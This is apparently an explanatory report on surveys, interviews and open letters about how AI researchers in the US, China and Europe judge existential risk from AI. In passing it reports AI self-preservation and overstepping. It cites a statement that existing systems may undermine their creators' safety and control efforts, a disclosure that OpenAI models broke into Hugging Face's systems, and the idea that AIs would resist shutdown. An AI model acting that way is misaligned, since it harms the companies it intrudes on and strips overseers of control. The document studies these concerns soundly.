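Of the UCL respondents, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a British government survey of the public, the shares were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes people who see an even balance, so it isn't a measure of enthusiasm. It may also include people with a substantial p(doom) who expect great benefits too.

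Such mixed views seem to be common. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted respondents by how they perceived risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, about twice the share among the public. Another 21% were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Scientists' optimism therefore doesn't mean they believe AI is safe.

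In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 1,013 American AI experts were more optimistic than the public about what AI would do, but O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation. Optimism and a wish for regulation also went together in Beijing.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

From 18 to 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They posted the questionnaire on online forums that only current students can use and paid respondents between 3 and 20 yuan, or at most about $2.80. They took several questions from American polls, which makes a rough comparison possible:

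| Question | Beijing students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% call it very or somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% call it at least moderately likely |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agree | 55% to 82%, depending on the poll |
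| Little or no worry about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |

The first two rows support the usual description of China as unconcerned. The students also put AI last in a list of possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But American adults also put AI last in a near-identical question from the research group Rethink Priorities, so this ranking is weak evidence that the students are unusually unconcerned. When Corvino and Li asked students which risks *from AI* concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The same students can therefore seem indifferent or fairly concerned, depending on whether the list includes threats other than AI, such as nuclear war.

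The last row also conflicts with the stereotype. The students were less likely than American adults to say that AI worried them little or not at all in their daily lives. Corvino and Li suggest that AI is more common in daily life in China, which might affect the answers.

A more serious difficulty is that the right-hand column describes adults in general, and students at an elite university may differ from the public of any country. There is some American evidence that they do. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. If elite students in America are that much less concerned than American voters, part of the gap between Beijing students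 and American adults may have nothing to do with China. Asking Harvard and Tsinghua students the same question at the same time would help settle this, but nobody seems to have done so.

Corvino and Li consider the students distinctive for being optimistic while strongly supporting regulation, because enthusiasts in other countries tend to want fewer rules. But the American experts in Pew's survey were also optimistic and wanted more regulation, so the combination may be normal among people who know the technology.

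Fear of the authorities could have affected some answers. The students were anonymous but had to give an ID from the messaging app WeChat to be paid. Corvino and Li consider most of their questions apolitical, except those on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where most answers matched government policy. On cooperation, 60.7% disagreed with the statement that AI would be developed safely without it, and 25.7% agreed. Corvino and Li take this to mean that the students think cooperation is necessary. Many of them probably do, but a pessimist who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed.

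The students' answers are limited evidence of what Chinese developers think. Both universities supply many of the engineers at Chinese AI companies, and Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, so some of these respondents will probably build advanced systems. But the poll was open to students of every subject, and none of them answered as someone with a product to release or shares to sell. At best, their opinions indicate what future employees believe before they are hired. Tsinghua students, who said they were more familiar with AI, were less likely than those at Peking University to think it would ever surpass human intelligence, which hints that technical knowledge affects these views.

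The poll and the higher risk estimates that AI Impacts got from researchers who had studied in Asia can both be correct, though they also seem to conflict. People who publish at international conferences may have met the arguments about existential risk more often than students of law or chemistry. The questions also differ. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement, so a student who thought there was a one-in-ten chance might easily be among the 64%.

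### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is almost certainly the Cybernews survey, which ran from 1 to 9 October and produced a matching figure. According to Playtech, Cybernews asked about the pace at which companies develop the most advanced models. Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted a slower pace and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, 54.9% in total, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

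With about a hundred respondents, the Cybernews survey is too small to establish a majority. Even if the sample had been drawn at random from all AI researchers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. A selection effect may also have distorted the result. In an extreme example, Kestin and Soares polled 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares on why superintelligence would kill everyone. The audience's median estimate of the risk was already about 50% before the talk, ten times the 2023 median among AI researchers, and rose to about 70% afterwards. Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised both estimates.

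About 44% of the Cybernews respondents were from Europe, 26% (roughly 27 people) from Asia and 21% (roughly 22 people) from North America. The published figures on pace are for the whole group. Regional results would be of little use because the Asian and North American groups are so small that their answers would have to differ by nearly thirty percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

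The respondents' other answers suggest why so many of them wanted to slow down. Of those surveyed, 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About a quarter thought such systems already existed. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad, so some respondents evidently wanted a slower pace without thinking disaster was the most likely outcome. The timing may also have influenced the answers, since Cybernews asked its questions a few weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news.

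In an earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A researcher could consistently oppose that pause and support a slower pace for OpenAI, because the two proposals differ. A pause until safety mechanisms exist could last for decades, and it would apply to research in general, including the respondents' own. The Cybernews question was about frontier models, which most researchers don't build, and even then only 15.7% chose a halt. In the association's survey, 82% also wanted any AGI that private companies develop to be under public control, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

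Support for a pause appears to be lower in China than in the United States, at least outside the profession. Of the Beijing students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI and 43% opposed it. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% of adults supported a similar pause. The comparison is again between students and the general public, and the polls were taken a year apart. In a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, support varied widely with the measure proposed. Corvino and Li report that 27% of respondents backed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and about 6% backed a pause on all research into large models. 91% agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

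## Interviews on why researchers disagree

In the most detailed recent interviews about the reasoning behind researchers' views on AGI risk, researchers at frontier companies and at universities disagreed about how far and how fast AI could improve itself. Frontier companies are concentrated in a few cities, so a disagreement between company and university researchers could easily look like one between regions.

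### Twenty-five conversations

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether AI would take over AI research, and what would happen if it did. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on self-improving AI and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study, and through earlier interviewees, whom the team asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five worked at other companies or non-profits.

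Field, the first author, read the transcripts and labelled recurring ideas. The team counted how many people held each position by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify the transcripts one at a time. Nobody checked whether a second human reader would have chosen the same labels, so the counts are approximate.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen argued that it would make other dangers worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain a permanent lead. These numbers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think, since many of the interviewees had published on the subject and the interviewer asked about its risks directly.

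In 16 transcripts, interviewees also questioned whether the improvements would compound into explosive growth, although only two people clearly dismissed the idea. At least 11 people must therefore have ranked automated research among the worst risks while doubting that it would lead to such growth. They seem to have thought that an unlikely outcome could still be a serious concern.

Much of the disagreement was about what AI still lacks. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people with a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The others thought AI would first need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or the ability to recognise a good idea. AI is relatively easy to train at programming because a computer can check whether a program runs. But no similar check can show which research idea will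 change a field, and even experienced scientists often guess wrong.

Owen, who interviewed eight researchers for the research group Epoch AI, notes that predictions of when AI will automate all AI research tasks range from years to centuries. More evidence may not settle this disagreement. After a workshop in July 2025, CSET concluded that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and so may interpret the same data differently. If AI began writing nearly all of a company's code but the company's progress barely accelerated, a sceptic could say that ideas and computing power had been the real constraint all along, while a believer could say that the last few human steps were slowing progress and would soon disappear.

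### Companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Those at universities were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected gradual, visible change instead of a sudden takeoff. All but five of the people interviewed ranked automated research among the worst risks, so at least four of the nine academics did.

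Company researchers said they had seen the progress for themselves. A former employee of a frontier company recalled hearing one argument after another for why AI would stall, and watching each of them fail. Academics have a longer history in mind, in which enthusiasts repeatedly promised thinking machines and did not deliver. Both groups are extrapolating from past predictions that failed. If remembering the enthusiasts' failures first-hand made researchers sceptical, older researchers should be less worried than younger ones. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. Professors may still pass their scepticism on to students too young to remember the failures.

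Company staff may also have better information. Field and colleagues report that half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while four expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, university researchers will judge progress from older or weaker systems. But a company researcher who sees an impressive model early still has to guess whether the next one will improve as much.

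The two groups also differ in what they can comfortably say at work. All seven current frontier employees described regular internal discussions of self-improving AI, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. A doctoral student said that people who raise the subject in universities risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A company researcher said academics could lose funding for such talk, but this is weaker evidence about universities because it came from someone at a company. Some academics may be more worried than they let on. Company employees could face the opposite pressure, since someone who thinks the discussion is silly has little reason to tell a boss who takes it seriously.

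Interviewees on the company side added that people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for frontier companies. This selection would produce a divide even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. The four former employees might help separate the two effects, but their views on the path ahead were mixed, and four people are too few to reveal much. A better test would be to survey new employees on their first day and again a year later. If they arrived with the same views as their colleagues, selection would be the likelier explanation.

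Sceptics attributed the disagreement to financial incentives, since frontier companies answer to investors, who may reward exaggeration, while academics answer to reviewers, who tend to punish it. This is a good reason to distrust a company's public forecasts, but a less convincing explanation of what research scientists said anonymously, since an investor would never know who had said it. However, people can sincerely believe things that benefit their employer, particularly if they own shares in it.

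Researchers are also less divided than a contrast between two cultures suggests. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues call for preparation for an intelligence explosion. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and professors at Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto. Field notes that the subject is gaining ground in universities, and that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, held a workshop on self-improving AI in 2026.

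### What interviewees said about China and Europe

Field and colleagues devote one paragraph to regional differences and call it speculative. Interviewees who knew Chinese research communities described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. A professor at a Chinese university said that when they raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies care about applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". Several interviewees with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar scepticism. A doctoral student contrasted it with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley.

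This is weak evidence about developers, because the professor was describing other people's opinions, and replies on a social network may come from anyone. The professor, the only interviewee identified as working in China, was also worried about AI, and predicted that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means" and that human researchers would become irrelevant. Quoting only the remark about Weibo would misrepresent the professor's own views.

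The comparison also doesn't separate region from employer. The professor and the student both work in universities, and Field and colleagues count only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies, all of which are American or American-owned. So when a European academic differs from a Silicon Valley engineer, the reason could be region or employer. To separate the two, the team would have needed to interview staff at companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

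Field found that interviewees disagreed on two independent questions, whether AI could improve itself far beyond human ability and whether the result would be good. A researcher can therefore doubt an intelligence explosion and still worry about weaker systems, or expect one and welcome it. This may help to explain how Chinese researchers could doubt an explosion while survey respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of existential risk.

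### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field had already looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about one in ten responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The safety researchers came mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

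Respondents rated statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The last three columns show average ratings:

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
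| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls their view "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The difference partly reflects how people think about technology that doesn't exist yet. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which starts from the question of what very advanced systems would be like. One respondent rejected all forecasts based on past trends, arguing that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below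 the smallest meaningful length in physics.

These are tendencies, and many people don't fit either description. The paper's abstract gives 78% for the last statement instead of 77%, but either way at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, just as someone can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of a plane crash and still want engineers to worry about it.

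Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, though industry researchers were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. This suggests that working for a technology company does not in itself make people worry, and the alarm that Field later found in interviews may be specific to frontier companies, although both comparisons involve small numbers. The safety researchers differed most from the rest, but there were probably only seven of them, since each of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh.

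### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any aim would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had "heard of" it, which understates respondents' familiarity with the term.

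The people who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it.

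The link is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a –0.23 correlation with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Seven safety researchers who know the term far better than everyone else, and are far more worried, could produce much of that correlation by themselves. Some respondents must also have accepted the main point of instrumental convergence without recognising the term, since half expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

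Concern about AI could also lead people to learn about safety research, rather than the other way round. A student who is frightened by AI may read about alignment and apply for a safety fellowship, while one who finds the idea absurd has no reason to learn the vocabulary. Field's most concerned respondents were, however, slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could therefore attribute their alarm to unfamiliarity with machine learning, using the same reasoning that attributes scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research.

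Field's survey included an experiment to test whether reading warnings about advanced technology makes people more concerned. The software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This counts against a strong effect from a few minutes' reading, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, because only about 22 people per text reached the final questions. The effect of months of reading or conversation is unknown.

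An hour of argument apparently had more effect at Soares's Harvard talk, where the audience was already unusually worried. Kestin and Soares report that of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is roughly what one would expect if the arguments persuade people the first time they hear them and have less effect after that.

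Before the talk, people in the same audience who knew the arguments well gave estimates no higher than those who barely knew them, which is some evidence against a simple link between knowledge and worry. But people who know nothing about AI risk and still attend a talk about human extinction are probably not typical newcomers. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares. Hearing the arguments probably raises concern among some newcomers, at least briefly. It is still unknown whether it has a lasting effect on professional researchers, who have their own reasons for doubt.

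*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examines whether warnings of catastrophe displace other concerns. According to the University of Zurich, people who encountered such warnings remained aware of present dangers. If learning about existential risk adds a worry without replacing one, a survey that asks only for people's greatest worry would record little change.

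### Two cities with the same opinions

If employer and exposure both affect concern, levels of concern could differ between regions even if location itself had no effect. Suppose that in each of two cities, 60% of AI researchers at frontier companies and 20% of those at universities are very worried about existential risk. If most researchers in the first city work for frontier companies and most in the second work for universities, a larger share of researchers in the first city will be very worried.

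| | Company staff | of whom worried | University researchers | of whom worried | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldport | 800 | 480 | 200 | 40 | 52% |
| Brenning | 100 | 60 | 900 | 180 | 24% |

Academics in Aldport and Brenning are equally worried, but a pollster who ignored employers would find more than twice as much worry in Aldport and might attribute the difference to local culture. A professor who moved from Aldport to Brenning would also misjudge her new colleagues if she relied on the local average.

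Such a gap equals the difference in the share of company staff multiplied by the difference in worry between employers. Here that is 70 percentage points times 0.4, or 28 points. In real cities the difference in staff share is probably much smaller, since most people who publish AI research have never worked for a frontier developer. If company staff made up 20% of researchers in one city and 2% in the other, the gap would shrink to about 7 points. Employer therefore better explains differences among the people who speak publicly about AI, many of whom run or work for frontier companies, than differences in surveys of all researchers.

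Exposure is harder to separate from place. Suppose people in Aldport worry more because they often meet AI safety researchers at parties. A statistician who compared only people with equal exposure would find no difference between the cities and might conclude that place didn't matter, even though people in Aldport had heard the arguments because they lived there. Something like this may have happened in the Bay Area's overlapping social circles. Place would then matter because of who lives there, and the effect could appear in any city that such people moved to.

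The best test would be to compare people who do the same job in different places, such as Google DeepMind staff in London and California, or machine-learning professors in Berkeley and Beijing. If their views still differed widely, that would suggest that place matters in some way beyond employer. Employer and exposure don't easily explain one survey result from 2023. Most frontier companies and AI safety organisations are in the United States and Britain, so these two factors should make researchers who studied in Asia less worried than the others, but their median estimate on the direct extinction questions was twice as high.

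## Who signs warnings about AI, and from where

Employees of American AI companies have signed public warnings about AI in large numbers, while the best-known Chinese signatories are professors. Companies in continental Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf barely appear on the lists that name signatories' employers. The lists might reflect where people are worried about AI, but they also depend on who could sign, what each warning committed them to and how their employers would react.

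| Statement | Released | Signatories | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Over 300 at launch | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| Oxford dialogue | 31 October 2023 | 19 | Registration and audits of powerful models, shutdown of dangerous ones |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | Almost 65,000 within weeks, later 134,015 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
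| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | Building the tools to slow AI development later |

The totals are not comparable. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement online, while the 19 names from Oxford came out of one small meeting.

### A priority and a pause

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote the extinction statement. Signatories agreed that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is a single sentence, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It had more than 300 signatories at launch, according to Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn*. Organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

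Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the statement on AI extinction. Executives at Microsoft and Google also signed, but none at Meta did, as a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, pointed out the day the statement was released. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed.

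The sentence contains no probability and proposes no remedy. A researcher who puts the risk at 60% could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 1%, because even a 1% chance of extinction might well deserve as much attention as a pandemic. In a preamble quoted by DW, the organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to help with this. The brevity probably brought in more names, but it also meant that signing revealed less about what each person believed.

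Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Apart from Elon Musk, leaders of AI companies did not sign it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* They probably avoided the pause letter because it called on their companies to stop work while rivals might continue, whereas the extinction statement required nothing of them. A change in their views on extinction is a less likely explanation, since only two months separated the two. Some people signed both, including Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records.

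### Chinese professors and one company head

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a group of scientists met at Ditchley Park near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, runs an institute at Tsinghua University. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text of their statement in English and Chinese, with all 19 names.

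Six of the 19 signatories worked at institutions in the United States, four in China, four in Britain, three in Canada and one in Switzerland. The list has no employer for the remaining person. The four in China worked at universities or research institutes, and the five in Britain and Switzerland were academics or policy researchers. Nobody on the list gave a frontier developer as an employer.

According to the English text, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text is firmer, using *jiang* ("will") instead of "may". The translator may not have intended the difference, but the Chinese signatories did not sign a milder version for readers in China.

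They also endorsed measures that would cost companies money. Leading developers would have to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and prove to regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross agreed red lines. A professor can support this without giving up anything, but a chief executive who signed would have to explain why the company was not already doing it. The lack of company heads on the Oxford list is therefore weak evidence of whether they feared extinction.

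One Chinese company head, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng, signed the next statement, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety* by FAR.AI, an American safety organisation. The statement came from the second dialogue, which took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

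Zhang's signature shows that the head of a frontier AI company in China can publicly warn of existential risk. But his company, Zhipu, looks more like an exception than a typical case. Zhipu was also the only Chinese frontier developer to join a set of international safety commitments that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had accepted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington.

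Three more dialogues followed. In Venice in 2024, participants described AI safety as a "global public good", according to Tsinghua University, and the signatories included a scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Yao and Geoffrey Hinton signed, was about systems that already exist. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* reports that the statement attributed to some of them the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". The scientists then presented it to senior Chinese officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies, though the executives' attendance does not show that they agreed with it.

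Many of the same people signed more than one of the five statements, so the statements are not five separate pieces of evidence about scientific opinion in China and the West. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, for example, signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The dialogues are better evidence that a stable group of senior scientists agrees than that the group is growing.

Signing seems to have carried little political risk for the Chinese professors. The Shanghai dialogue took place on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter's *Special Edition*. Tsinghua University itself publicised the 2026 meeting in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. But a famous professor may have more freedom than an engineer at a private company, so this is weak evidence about what the engineer could safely sign.

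### Signing a ban

Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures, despite its title. The institute later put the total at 134,015. Much of that growth must have come from publicity, since the text had not changed.

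Some press coverage described the demand as broader than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) refers to AGI in its headline, where the statement refers to superintelligence. A researcher who wants AI that can do a doctor's job, but nothing far beyond human ability, could sign the actual statement but not the one SiliconANGLE described.

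Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute's selection of prominent names also includes Hinton, Bengio, two executives of AI companies, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The executives are Emad Mostaque, who founded the British company Stability AI, and a Peng Zhang whose company the institute does not give. He may be the head of Zhipu, but the name is common. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not in the selection, and an organisation campaigning for a ban would surely have mentioned them if they had signed.

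A company head might think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and still refuse to sign a call for a ban, believing that a ban would be unenforceable or would hand the lead to someone less careful. The signatories' stated worries also included people losing their economic role, so someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could support the ban to protect jobs. Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, two right-wing American broadcasters, signed the same text as Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and they probably did not all have the same danger in mind.

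### Over a thousand employees

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more cautious. Its signatories see "a real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. The statement does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and signatories do not have to agree that AI should slow down now.

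AFP nonetheless said the request was for help in slowing the release of advanced models (*AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, The Standard). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He appears to have been right about many of them, but not all.

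The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 entries. Most came from a few employers:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The others included six people at Thinking Machines, an American start-up, three at a company called Inherent, and one each at Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. None of the employers identified on the list is Chinese, Indian, Japanese or from the Gulf. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* named Mistral, France's leading developer, alongside OpenAI and Google on the basis of one anonymous signatory. The total had risen to 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

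The list gives signatories' employers but not where they work. Someone in Google DeepMind's London office appears under Google, so it is clearer that signatories are concentrated in American companies than that they are concentrated in America. One Anthropic employee, Christian Ryan, said in his comment that he was a foreign national.

Signing rates are more informative than totals. Andrew Trask compared the signatures that evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn's staff numbers are rough, and the DeepMind figure is probably too high because it counts signatories from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business.

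Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, yet Anthropic's employees were three times as likely to sign. Location cannot explain this difference, and errors on LinkedIn are unlikely to explain one so large. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, or the organisers may have had more friends there. Nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed a statement that their chief executive supported, but it is unlikely that all of them were unconcerned.

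Meta's participation also shows that a company's apparent position can change while its location stays the same. No Meta executive signed the 2023 extinction statement. Three years later, after LeCun had left, its chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and 61 colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier*. By then Meta had new research leaders, *Pacing the Frontier* was worded more mildly than the 2023 statement, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any of these could explain the change.

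### What the employees meant

Seventy people left comments with their signatures on launch day, and they disagreed strongly. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build uncontrolled systems smarter than people. But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared that careless pacing could do more harm than good.

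They could all sign because the request was only for preparation. Someone who expects disaster wants the tools at once, while someone who considers disaster unlikely may still want them as a precaution. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, also signed this text, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a few weeks later. Readers could not tell from the signatures that these two were more worried than Hadfield.

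Nate Soares of MIRI considers this vagueness a fault because the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking while many signatories are thinking of AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less prominent signatories. Soares is right that outsiders learn less from the statement than its signatories could have told them. Mowshowitz's defence confirms that the signatures are a poor measure of belief, since organisers who write for the widest possible agreement will collect names from people who agree on little else.

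### Why a name may be missing

People who agree with a statement still have to hear about it, qualify to sign it and be willing to sign. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 employees, half of whom agree with a warning. At one company, 80% of those who agree hear about it in time, and 40% of those who hear are willing to sign, which produces 320 signatures. At the other, both figures are 10%, which produces 10. The first list would be 32 times as long as the second, although the same share of each workforce agrees with the warning.

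Employers can strongly affect how willing people are to sign warnings. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that two years later, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported *Pacing the Frontier*, so the rise from 13 signatories to more than a thousand can't be attributed to growing alarm alone. Even with this support, 267 of the launch-day signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

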